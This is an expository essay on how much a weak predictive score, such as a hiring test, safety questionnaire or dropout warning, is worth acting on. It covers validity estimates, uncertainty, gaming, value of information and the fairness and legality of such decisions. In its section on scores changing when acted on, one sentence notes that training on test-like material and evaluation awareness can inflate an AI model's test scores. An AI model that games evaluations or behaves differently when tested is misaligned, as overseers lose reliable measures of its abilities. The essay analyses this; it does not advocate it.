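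The figure for cognitive ability has since fallen further. Sackett and colleagues reported a preliminary estimate of .23 from studies done in this century, and the published version, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), put it at .22, from 153 samples with 40,740 people. One proposed reason is that fewer jobs are in manufacturing and more depend on teamwork, so performance ratings now cover much that ability tests don't predict. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, suggest that employers who screen on degrees have made the applicants for any given job more alike in ability. They report that the share of variance in performance explained by ability has fallen by a factor of up to 16, from 42.3 percent to 2.6 percent. In terms of r, that is a fourfold drop, from .65 to .16.

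### The case for correcting anyway

Critics think the new estimates are too low. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that the method an employer originally used to select people could plausibly correlate as highly as .90 with the test under study, and that hiring 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also say that the correction method Sackett and colleagues chose understates the effect of range restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that missing information about restriction doesn't mean there was no restriction. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national norms for job applicants, reduced somewhat because people who apply for the same job are more alike.

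In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour correction whenever researchers have the necessary information, and that the situations their critics describe are uncommon. They had also calculated that, under the most restriction they considered plausible on average, the estimate for cognitive ability rises only from .31 to .34, and the one for structured interviews from .42 to .45.

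Oh, Mendoza and Le quote a finding from a meta-analysis by Schmitt (1984) that studies of current employees and studies of applicants give roughly equal validities. But Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, point out that the quotation leaves out the rest of the sentence. Ability tests had an average validity of .34 among current employees, .30 among applicants whose scores the employer did not use, and .26 where the employer had used the test to hire. These figures support Sackett and colleagues' main point, that a correction suited to studies where the test was used to hire is too large for the others. They don't show that range restriction among current employees is negligible for every test, so the revised validities may still be a little low.

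For the employer with 200 jobs to fill, an ability test would be worth $2.9 million a year at a validity of .51, $1.7 million at .31 and $1.2 million at .22. Any of these amounts easily justifies a test that costs $50,000 to give. But an employer choosing between an ability test and structured interviews would have found them tied in 1998 and would now find interviews clearly better.

### Chance, publication and differences between settings

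Even a study with no restriction and perfect ratings gives only an estimate. To find its margin of error, statisticians take the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, which puts it on a scale where errors are roughly bell-shaped. They then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of cases, and convert the results back. If r is .40 in a study of 22 cases, the converted value is .42 and the margin is .45, so the 95 percent interval for r runs from about −.03 to .70. The score might be useless, or it might predict better than any hiring method in the table. Researchers who compare a couple of dozen AI models face the same uncertainty.

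With r = .30 and 200 randomly chosen cases, the 95% confidence interval is .17 to .42. Narrowing it to .05 on either side of the estimate takes about 1,300 cases. Corrections widen the interval because they multiply the error along with the estimate. Among the employer's 200 hires, r was .145, with an interval of .01 to .28. Correcting for range restriction raises the estimate to .30 and widens the interval to .01 to .53.

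Chance distorts published coefficients more when journals prefer positive results. In a study of 50 people, r has to be about .28 to reach statistical significance. If journals published only significant results, published studies of this size would report a validity of about .28 or more for a test whose true validity is .10.

In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) looked for this bias in 113 correlations between job performance and scores on questionnaires about how dependable and organised people are. The average correlation was .19 in journal articles and .12 in other sources. Most of their adjustments lowered the overall average from .16 to between .12 and .14. One method gave .19, but they set it aside because it tends to overestimate when studies differ from each other. They conclude that the literature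 overstates validity by about .06. An error of that size would lead the employer to overestimate the yearly gain by about $340,000. Some of the gap between journals and other sources could have another cause, such as better-designed questionnaires in published studies.

True validity also differs between settings. The average for structured interviews is .42, but Sackett and colleagues recommend thinking of it as .42 plus or minus .24. Some employers train their interviewers well and others take shortcuts, and "overall performance" means different things in different firms. In the worst tenth of settings, a structured interview predicts no better than the average unstructured one.

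A cautious employer might therefore prefer the life-history questionnaire. Its average validity is .04 lower, which would cost the employer about $220,000 a year, but the validity it exceeds in nine settings out of ten is .08 higher. Since the gain is proportional to r, an employer that cares only about the expected gain should choose by average validity.

### What a score adds to what is already known

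An employer that already interviews its applicants needs to know how much better it would predict with the test as well. This improvement is the test's incremental validity. If two predictors have validities r₁ and r₂ and correlate r₁₂ with each other, the validity of their best weighted combination is

R = √((r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)).

The earlier figure of .36 for the combined validity of the employer's test (.30) and unstructured interviews (.19) rests on the assumption that the two are unrelated. But in the 1998 summary, ability tests and unstructured interviews correlated at .38, and that overlap lowers the combined validity to .31. Adding the test to the interviews then raises validity by .12, worth about $680,000 a year, while adding the interviews to the test raises it by only .01.

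A score's own validity can be a poor guide to what it adds to existing predictors. Suppose an employer already has a predictor with a validity of .50. A new score with a validity of .30 that correlates .60 with the old one adds nothing, because its validity comes entirely from that overlap. A new score with a validity of only .15 would raise the combined validity to .52 if it were uncorrelated with the old one.

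This is why revising the estimates for individual predictors lowered the validity of whole hiring systems so little. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every possible combination of five common predictors, from single ones to all five together. The average was .51 with the old estimates and .47 with the new ones. They also removed the ability test from a set of six predictors. This lowered the combined validity from .66 to .46 with the old estimates, but only from .61 to .56 with the new ones. An employer that already uses the other five has much less reason to add an ability test than the test's validity of .31 suggests.

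### Outcomes seen only for those let through

The correction for range restriction works for the employer because marks alone decided who was hired. Correcting is harder when the decision also depended on something else.

Suppose the employer hires the 200 applicants with the highest sum of test score and structured interview score. The interview has a validity of .42 and, for simplicity, is unrelated to the test. Anyone hired with a low test score must have done very well in the interview, so they will usually be a good worker. In the normal model, the test's correlation with performance falls from .30 among applicants to about .03 among the hires, and correcting for the hires' narrower spread of test scores would hardly change the lower figure. The employer might well drop the test as worthless.

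The employer can recover the .30 with another standard formula if it kept the interview scores, but not if the deciding factor was an impression that nobody wrote down. A bank has the same problem when its loan officers approve some applicants with poor credit scores for reasons they never record, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

One remedy is to collect scores without using them. In some of its studies, the US Employment Service tested applicants but withheld the results from employers, so the scores could not influence who was hired. An employer can also hire a few people at random. On average, each would produce about $8,400 a year less than someone hired from the top fifth on the test, so 20 random hires would cost about $168,000 a year. Twenty cases would also give a very wide confidence interval for the coefficient, so the employer would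 have to repeat the random hiring for several years to learn much.

### When acting on a score changes it

People who know that a score matters will try to raise it. If practice raises every applicant's score by the same amount, the ranking and r stay the same. But if some applicants get much more coaching than others, and their gains are unrelated to job performance, r falls. When the coaching gains vary as much as the original scores did, an r of .30 drops to .21. Developers can coach an AI model in a similar way by training it on material that resembles a test, and evaluation awareness may have the same effect without anyone intending it.

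In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward or penalise schools according to their pupils' results on a new state test. In a 1998 study for the research institute RAND, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that fourth-graders' reading scores on this test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994. Kentucky's fourth-graders made no gain in reading on a national test that had no consequences for schools, so a higher score on the state test was no longer good evidence of better reading.

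Distorted scores can also ruin a cut score even when r is unchanged. The employer trains workers who score above 1.41 on its safety questionnaire, about 8 percent of them. If all workers learned to answer in ways that lowered their scores by half a standard deviation, the same cut score would flag fewer than 3 percent, even though just as many workers would have accidents.

A score can also appear less valid because the action based on it works. If the safety course always prevents accidents, the 80 or so workers who take it will have none, while about 40 of the other 920 will have one. An analyst who didn't know about the course would find that high scorers had the fewest accidents and might recommend abandoning the questionnaire.

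Models of pneumonia deaths had a very similar problem. In the 1990s researchers used hospital records to build models that predicted which patients were likely to die, and Rich Caruana and colleagues described the results in 2015. One model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals knew of the danger and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

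To avoid this mistake, analysts need a record of who received the action. They can then estimate r from data collected before the action began, or from people who missed it for an unrelated reason, such as a full course. Deliberately leaving some flagged workers untrained would give cleaner evidence, but it is hard to justify when the accidents are serious.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the decision

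An employer that is unsure about r can repeat its calculation at the low end of the interval. Suppose it estimated .30 for the hiring test from 200 unselected people, so the interval is .17 to .42. At .17, using the test instead of hiring at random is still worth about $950,000 a year. Adding the test to unstructured interviews is worth about $150,000, three times what it costs. Replacing the interviews with the test would lose money, because the interviews have a higher validity, .19. The employer can therefore add the test with some confidence, but it needs better evidence before dropping the interviews.

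For the safety questionnaire, r affects both the gain and the best cut score. If r is .30, the employer should train workers who score above 1.41. If r is .17, the cut score should be 2.25, which only about 1 percent of workers exceed. The employer has to choose a cut score without knowing r. The gains per 1,000 workers are roughly as follows.

| True r | Train above 1.41 | Train above 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
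| .17 | −$8,000 | $1,400 |
| .30 | $23,000 | $10,000 |
| .42 | $59,000 | $21,000 |

The lower cut score loses money if r is below about .21, but it is still worth using because the possible loss is small and the likely gain is more than twice that of the stricter cut score. An employer that chose the stricter cut score to guard against the worst plausible r would give up $13,000 per 1,000 workers at the most likely r to avoid a possible loss of $8,000. The stricter cut score would make sense if needless training did much more harm than the $1,000 it costs here.

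The interval for an accident questionnaire would be wider than .17 to .42 if it came from 200 workers, because only about 10 of them would have an accident. The employer could start with the lower cut score and record accidents among the workers it doesn't train. If accidents are about as common just below the cut score as among low scorers, r is probably lower than the employer assumed, and the employer should raise the cut score or stop using the questionnaire.

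## Is it better to improve the score or to act on more cases?

Waiting for a better score, as people who distrust a weak one often want to do, leaves cases without help in the meantime. The money spent on improving the score could also have paid to help more people.

### Act, test or do nothing

A doctor who suspects a disease can treat the patient, test first, or do neither. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, and the doctor should test only when the probability falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because a positive result would not justify treatment, or would do so too rarely to make the test worthwhile. Above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would too rarely be a good reason not to treat.

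Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds the thresholds by comparing the expected costs of the three options. With T and F again for the shares of true cases and of other cases that the test flags, B and H for the benefit and harm of acting, and c for the cost of the test,

lower threshold = (F × H + c) / (T × B + F × H)

upper threshold = ((1 − F) × H − c) / ((1 − T) × B + (1 − F) × H).

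For the employer with the $1,000 safety course, B is $9,000 and H is $1,000. The assessor from the earlier example charges $100 per worker and flags 90 percent of workers who would have an accident and 5 percent of the others. Assessment is then worthwhile for workers whose risk is between the thresholds of 1.8 and 46 percent. Judging by the questionnaire, about 88 percent of workers have a risk above 1.8 percent and nobody is near 46 percent, so the employer should have nearly everyone assessed. Even assessing all 1,000 workers would gain about $258,000, compared with $23,000 from the questionnaire alone. If an assessment cost $765, the two thresholds would meet at the action threshold of 10 percent, and at any higher price the employer should assess nobody.

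A weak test can change decisions only over a much narrower range of prior risks. If the assessor were free, an assessment could change the decision for any worker with a prior risk between 0.6 and 51 percent. A free questionnaire that flags the top fifth of scorers could do so only if the prior risk were between about 5 and 13 percent.

The range also depends on the stakes. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a study in which doctors decided what to do for imaginary hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The doctors' answers implied that they should treat without waiting for a rapid test if the probability of tuberculosis was above 23 percent for an unstable patient, or above 97 percent for a stable one. The test was the same, but a missed case would do more harm to the unstable patient.

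Decisions about when to stop waiting have a similar structure. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which a firm can pay in each period for more information about a new technology. The firm should adopt the technology if its expected benefit is high, reject it if the benefit is low, and keep investigating in between. The thresholds for adopting and rejecting converge as the firm learns more, so it eventually has to decide.

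### What waiting is worth

The expected value of information is the expected result of deciding after the information arrives, minus the expected result of the best decision available now. It is zero if the information could not change the decision. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applies the idea to uncertainty about whether a risk score is worth using. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the expected gain in net benefit from a validation study of a given size.

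Suppose the employer has no assessor and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its questionnaire has r = .30, and a 25 percent chance each of .17 and .42. Using the gains already worked out for each case, training everyone above the lower cut score of 1.41 is worth an average of $24,250 a year for 1,000 new workers. A study that revealed r exactly would change that choice only if r were .17, when switching to the stricter cut score would save $9,400 a year. There is a one in four chance of this, so the study is worth at most $2,350 a year. If the employer trained nobody for a year while it waited for the results, it would need more than ten years to make up the loss.

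Waiting looks better if a much stronger questionnaire is coming. In the normal model, the best cut score gains about $38,000 per 1,000 workers if r is .35 and $98,000 if r is .50. The table shows five-year totals if the new questionnaire takes two years to develop, excluding development costs.

| Policy | Gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Use r = .30 throughout | $115,000 |
| Train nobody for two years, then use r = .35 | about $115,000 |
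| Train nobody for two years, then use r = .50 | $294,000 |
| Use r = .30 for two years, then r = .50 | $340,000 |

The employer gains nothing by waiting for a questionnaire with r = .35 but gains a lot by waiting for one with r = .50. Even then, it does best if it uses the weak questionnaire until the strong one is ready. Holding off makes sense only if using the weak questionnaire now would prevent or delay the improvement, or would do more harm than good.

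Delay can reverse the ranking of two tests. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, imagined a chemical that reaches 350 million people and might be deadly. A rough toxicity test takes one year and costs $5,000, and a precise one takes five years and costs $5 million. If both gave instant results, the precise test would be worth more, $36.7 billion compared with $31.4 billion. With the delays included, the rough test is worth more, $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion. These figures are for a regulator that knows very little about the chemical and acts only when it is confident that the risk exceeds a target. In two scenarios where the same regulator started with less uncertainty about toxicity, the precise test was worth more even after the delay.

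A similar calculation can favour waiting. In *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025) propose that a drug regulator should consider the evidence sufficient once patients would lose at least as much health by waiting for more research as the research would save. In their example, a new drug seems to cure 65 percent of patients and the standard treatment 55 percent, but both figures are uncertain. Another trial would take two years to report. Patients would lose 127.4 years of healthy life because of the delay, but the trial would save 435.5 by making a wrong choice less likely, so the regulator should wait.

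That result depends on whether the patients who wait can take the drug later. The calculation subtracts a tenth of a healthy year for each year a patient goes without it, which is reasonable if they can. If the 900 patients who received the standard treatment in the meantime could never benefit from the drug, they would lose about 790 healthy years in total, and the regulator should approve it at once.

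### Better prediction or more places

Many programmes have too few places for everyone they could help. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asks whether such a programme should spend its next dollar on prediction or on places, and defines

prediction-access ratio = gain from serving slightly more people / gain from predicting slightly better.

In Perdomo's linear model, the benefit that each person would get from the programme follows a bell curve, and the programme serves the people with the highest predicted benefits. Averaged over the whole population, the total benefit is

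a × m + r × SD × h,

where a is the share of people served, m is the average benefit, SD is the standard deviation of benefits, r is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, and h is the height of the bell curve at the cut score. A lottery for the places would achieve a × m. The rest is Brogden's hiring formula again, with benefit in place of job performance.

A better score improves the choice of the few people served, whereas an extra place adds one more person's whole benefit. If the share served is small, and the average benefit is small compared with the spread of benefits, the ratio is roughly

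√(share of variance explained) / share of people served.

If a score explains 1 percent of the variance (r = .10) and the programme serves 1 percent of people, the ratio of r to the share served is .10 / .01, or 10. Serving another 1 percent of people would do about ten times as much good as raising r from .10 to .11.

Perdomo proves that the formula holds to within a factor of four when the programme serves fewer than 5 percent of people, with an extra term that favours more places if the average benefit is positive. In this case, where the average benefit is close to zero, a direct calculation gives a ratio of about 8. In a population of 100,000, increasing the places from 1,000 to 2,000 would do as much good as raising r from .10 to .18.

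The ratio also depends on the size of the improvement in prediction. Increasing the variance explained from 1 to 2 percent raises r from .10 to .14 and lowers the ratio from 8 to about 2. With a ratio of 8, adding places is the better investment unless serving another 1 percent of people costs more than eight times as much as raising r by .01.

### Finding the people in most trouble

Public employment offices often want to find the jobseekers who are likely to be out of work longest, even if other people would gain more from help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, judge a score by the share of these jobseekers it identifies. They use the same normal model as Taylor and Russell, and measure how well the score predicts by r squared.

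They conclude that prediction is a "first and last-mile effort", because improving a score helps most when it explains almost none of the variance or almost all of it. If the score explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variance, and the office can screen no more people than are at risk, adding one percentage point of screening capacity finds more at-risk people than explaining one more percentage point of the variance.

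The result for very weak scores comes from measuring prediction by r squared. Increasing the variance explained from 0 to 1 percent raises r from 0 to .10, while increasing it from 15 to 16 percent raises r only from .387 to .400. The first improvements have no such advantage when they are measured in equal steps of r.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the model on German records of 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. About 15 percent of these periods lasted over a year, which German law defines as long-term unemployment. Their prediction model explained 15 percent of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed. By screening the 10 percent of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, an office would find 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and by screening 25 percent it would find 56 percent. To find three quarters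 of them, it would have to screen about 40 percent of all jobseekers.

They also tried a decision tree simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper. Using it instead of the complex model reduced the value of screening by 1 to 8 percent, and an office could make up that loss by screening more people. An office should probably use the tree if hiring another caseworker costs less than maintaining a complex model.

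### When more places are the wrong answer

Perdomo's results apply only to help that benefits most recipients, in programmes whose costs are known. The German study assumes that screening someone who doesn't need it does no harm. Neither study covers actions that hurt people when the score is wrong, such as invasive medical examinations. In those cases, a better score can prevent harm.

The employer offering the $1,000 safety course has no limit on places and already trains everyone above its action threshold, so training anyone else would lose money on average. It could increase its gain only through better prediction or a cheaper or more effective course.

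Perdomo's model also requires a score that predicts how much each person will benefit from help. Most scores predict who will have a bad outcome, and those people may not be the ones who would benefit most. Suppose tutoring lowers one student's risk of dropping out from 60 to 58 percent and another's from 30 to 15 percent. A risk score would prioritise the first student, although the second would gain far more. A high correlation between risk scores and dropping out doesn't show who would benefit, so researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not receive help, ideally in a randomised trial.

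### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for each middle-school student. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders against their later graduation records. About 97 percent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students. The score's accuracy index was .80, well above the .68 for the employer's safety questionnaire.

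To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were nearly identical, but schools had more reason to help the labelled ones. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to 12. The warnings may therefore have done nothing or a great deal of good, since 5 points is roughly the gap between a somewhat below-average school in Wisconsin and a very good one. The comparison cannot measure the effect on students far from the cut-off.

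The researchers then built a second model that used only information about schools and districts. The 11 percent of students it ranked as most at risk had a graduation rate of 68 percent, compared with 61 percent for the 11 percent picked by a model that also used individual data. The researchers argue that if help adds 5 percentage points to any student's chance of graduating, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. With about 65,000 students in each grade, that is around 360 a year. Under that assumption, even a perfect forecast of who would drop out could not increase the number. They conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that works.

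That argument depends on how the help works. If it instead prevented one in eight dropouts, it would produce about 350 extra graduates a year with the individual scores and 290 with the school-level ones, because the individual scores identify more students who would otherwise drop out. School-level targeting also tends to miss struggling students in good schools. Wisconsin has little evidence on how the help works, because the department never told schools what to do for flagged students or systematically recorded what the schools did (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

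## Is it legitimate to decide about individuals on a weak score?

A mistaken dropout warning does a student little harm, but other decisions based on weak scores can deprive people of a job or their freedom. Two objections to such decisions remain even when they do more good than harm overall. One is that we can't learn anything about a particular person from statistics about a group. The other is that it is unfair to make that person bear the harm of a policy that mainly benefits others.

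### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes an early version of the statistical objection, made by the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1942. Allport denied that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, each of them has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. He argued that each is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, for reasons in his own life.

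In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to put numbers on the problem. They used results from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine risk categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 offenders (35 percent) had committed another violent act. The standard formula they used gives a 95 percent interval for a group's rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

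where p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. With n = 116, the interval runs from 27 to 44 percent. To get an interval for one offender, they set n to 1, which gives 3 to 91 percent. They concluded that the results were virtually meaningless for individuals.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that the second interval is not an interval for any quantity. The formula works on counts of people, and a sample of one person cannot have a reoffending rate of 35 percent. A smaller n makes the estimate of the group's rate less precise but does not turn it into an estimate of one member's risk.

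They then show that no other formula could do better with these data. In one imaginary population, every offender has a 60 percent risk. In another, 60 percent of offenders are certain to reoffend and the rest never will, as Allport believed. If researchers see each person's outcome only once, the two populations produce the same data. Researchers can estimate a person's own risk of migraines or epileptic seizures because these recur, but they can't repeatedly release the same offenders to see how often they reoffend. If courts insisted on a narrow interval for each individual's risk, they would have to reject a psychiatrist's opinion as well.

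A decision doesn't require such an interval. An official who acts on 100 people from either population should expect 60 true cases and 40 false alarms. Imrey and Dawid add that we would at least consider taking precautions if there were a 50 percent chance of an attempted murder next week, even though the outcome would be as hard to predict as a coin toss.

The objection is right that a risk estimate depends on what the forecaster knows. A worker who scores two standard deviations above average on the employer's safety questionnaire has an accident risk of about 14 percent. If the accurate assessor from the earlier example then clears the same worker, the risk falls to about 1.7 percent. Both figures can be correct given the information behind them, so the worker can reasonably complain if the employer ignores better evidence that it could easily get. Two equally respectable scores can also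 disagree about the same person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions in which reviewers saw a score from one of two models. Which score they saw did not systematically sway their decisions, but some applicants were still unlucky enough to be given the less favourable one.

### What would replace the score?

Someone who refuses to use group statistics still has to decide, usually by relying on judgment, which also draws on other people's cases. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, whom Recht also quotes, asked in 1952 how doctors could choose a treatment from their experience with past patients if every patient were unique. Paul Meehl accepted that cases are unique, but his position was closer to Hill's than to Allport's.

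Psychologists have compared formulas with human judgment many times. In a 1943 study, counsellors interviewed new college students and then predicted their grades, with access to personality inventories and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high-school grades predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 such comparisons. The formula was clearly better in 64, the human experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as the one between correlations of .50 and .57. For the employer with 200 jobs to fill, an extra .07 of validity would be worth about $390,000 a year. In most of the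 studies, the experts had more information than the formula, and their experience made little or no difference.

Later reviews reached the same conclusion. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that predictions are consistently worse when experts combine the data in their heads than when a formula does it. For job performance, a formula improved prediction by more than 50 percent, according to the abstract on Decision Science News. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments about offenders and found that the tools predicted violent offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did.

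Recht thinks formulas beat experts almost by definition, because researchers score both on their average accuracy. If 14 of every 100 workers with the same questionnaire score have accidents, a forecaster who knows only the score minimises the average squared error by assigning each of them a 14 percent risk. An expert can do better only by knowing something that isn't in the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl proposed recording the cases in which experts overrule the formula and checking how often they are right.

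This evidence supports tested formulas for questions with a few possible answers, not every product that produces a number. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of no company selling automated hiring tools that has allowed an independent audit of their validity. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the applicant's score considerably. Human input can still be useful, since an employer can have interviewers rate each applicant on a fixed scale and use a formula to combine the ratings with the test scores.

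### Who pays for the errors?

The employer's hiring test leads it to reject 366 of the 500 applicants who would do well, whereas hiring at random would reject 400 of them. When the number of places is fixed, even a weak score reduces the number of good candidates who are rejected, though some of those it rejects would have been hired in a random draw.

The total burden may still fall on fewer people. If five employers each picked a fifth of the same applicants at random, each applicant would have a 67 percent chance of at least one offer. If all five used the same test and cut score, they would all reject the same bottom four-fifths.

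There is no fixed number of people who must be punished or investigated. If the security agency used no polygraph, the 1,598 loyal employees who fail at the lenient cut-off would carry on working, so they are harmed only because of the test.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make the most developed case against deciding about people this way. They criticise systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base decisions on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight important examples, including systems for bail, hiring and loans, and looked for seven flaws in each. Some are familiar by now, such as gaming, unrepresentative data and the gap between predicting a bad outcome and preventing it.

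Another flaw is predicting the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues describe a health programme that chose patients by their predicted medical costs, although people with poor access to care can be very ill and still have low costs. They also discuss a bail tool developed using 1.5 million cases. In some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so courts detained too many people.

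Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems, though some of it comes from similar systems or from their own analysis. They conclude in the 2023 draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. In the version published in 2024, they make the milder claim that such systems fail on their own terms.

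One reply is that human decision-makers have many of the same flaws. A judge also sees arrests instead of crimes, and a rehearsed answer can easily impress an interviewer. Another reply is that some algorithms do a lot of good. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found that each produced large benefits at no net cost to the government, though they called for more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion. But even if the total benefit is large, someone whom the system wrongly refused still has a complaint.

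Wang and colleagues are less convincing when they count limited accuracy as a flaw in itself. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer claimed an accuracy index of .76 to .83, but independent researchers measured .63. The false claim is a scandal, but an index of .63 does not by itself make a score useless, since the employer's safety questionnaire saves money at .68. Their demand that developers carry the burden of proof is much more persuasive, because applicants and defendants can't run a validity study.

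They also suggest partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. If the employer drew its 200 hires at random from the top-scoring half of applicants, about 120 would do well, compared with 134 if it hired from the top down and 100 if it ignored the test. The lottery would produce 14 fewer good hires than top-down hiring, but 500 people would have a chance of a job instead of 200.

### Unequal effects on groups

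A score's errors can also fall unevenly between groups. Sackett and colleagues list the gap, in standard deviations, between the average scores of white and Black people on common hiring tools. The last two columns below apply the normal model with a cut score that a fifth of white applicants pass, on the assumption that scores are equally spread out in both groups.

| Predictor | Validity | Gap in average score | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of pass rates |
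|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | 0.79 | 5% | .26 |
| Work sample | .33 | 0.67 | 7% | .33 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | 0.54 | 8% | .42 |
| Structured interview | .42 | 0.23 | 14% | .71 |
| Integrity test | .31 | 0.10 | 17% | .87 |

Weak validity makes a large gap between groups harder to justify. If a given ability score predicts the same job performance whatever the applicant's race, then at a validity of .31, a score gap of .79 standard deviations implies a performance gap of only .31 × .79, or about .24 standard deviations. If doing well means performing above the white average, about 50 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants would do well. But among those who would do well, 27 percent of the white applicants and only 8 percent of the Black applicants would pass the test.

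Structured interviews now show higher validity than ability tests and more equal pass rates, so an employer choosing between the two doesn't have to trade one goal for the other. Employers that combine several tools still face a trade-off, because dropping the ability test slightly lowers the combined validity.

Courts face a related problem with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Wang and colleagues point out that when reoffending is more common in one group, a calibrated score cannot guarantee equal false-alarm rates. A perfect score would avoid this conflict because it would produce no false alarms.

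Some philosophers object less to statistics than to judging people by their group. *People are not coins* (2022) discusses David Miller's view that whether a candidate deserves a job cannot depend on statistics about the candidate's group, and Richard Arneson's reply that individual evidence also rests on generalisations. The employer's test blurs the distinction between individual and group evidence, because the mark is the applicant's own but only other people's results show what it predicts. The distinction still matters in practice, because an applicant can practise for a numerical test but can't easily change neighbourhood or family wealth.

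### What US law requires of a test

The US Supreme Court set the basic rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing marks on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. This excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and employees who had never met the requirements were performing well. The Court held that, whatever the employer's intentions, civil rights law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance.

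In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress codified the rule that even a job-related test can be unlawful if the employer refuses an alternative that would meet its needs with less effect on the excluded group. The same law forbids employers from adjusting scores or setting different cutoffs by race, which rules out the simplest way to close a gap in selection rates.

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by four federal agencies, generally treated a test as having an adverse impact if one group's pass rate was below four fifths of the highest group's. In the table above, only the integrity test reached four fifths. An employer could defend a test that had an adverse impact with a study showing a statistically significant correlation between test scores and job performance, ordinarily at the 5 percent level.

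The agencies set no minimum r and wrote that none applies to all employment situations. Significance alone is a lenient standard for a large employer, because almost any correlation is significant in a big enough study. The agencies therefore promised to look closely at tests that had a large adverse impact and only a low correlation from a large study. The employer's study of its 200 hires, with r = .145, would only just reach significance. If its test had the gap between groups typical of ability tests, rejected applicants could also argue that the employer should have used structured interviews instead.

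In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants could still sue.

### What makes a weak score easier to act on

Wang and colleagues accept that a decision needs more justification when the consequences are severe, when people have no alternative, and when it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A travel company, for example, hardly needs to justify sending advertisements to the wrong people.

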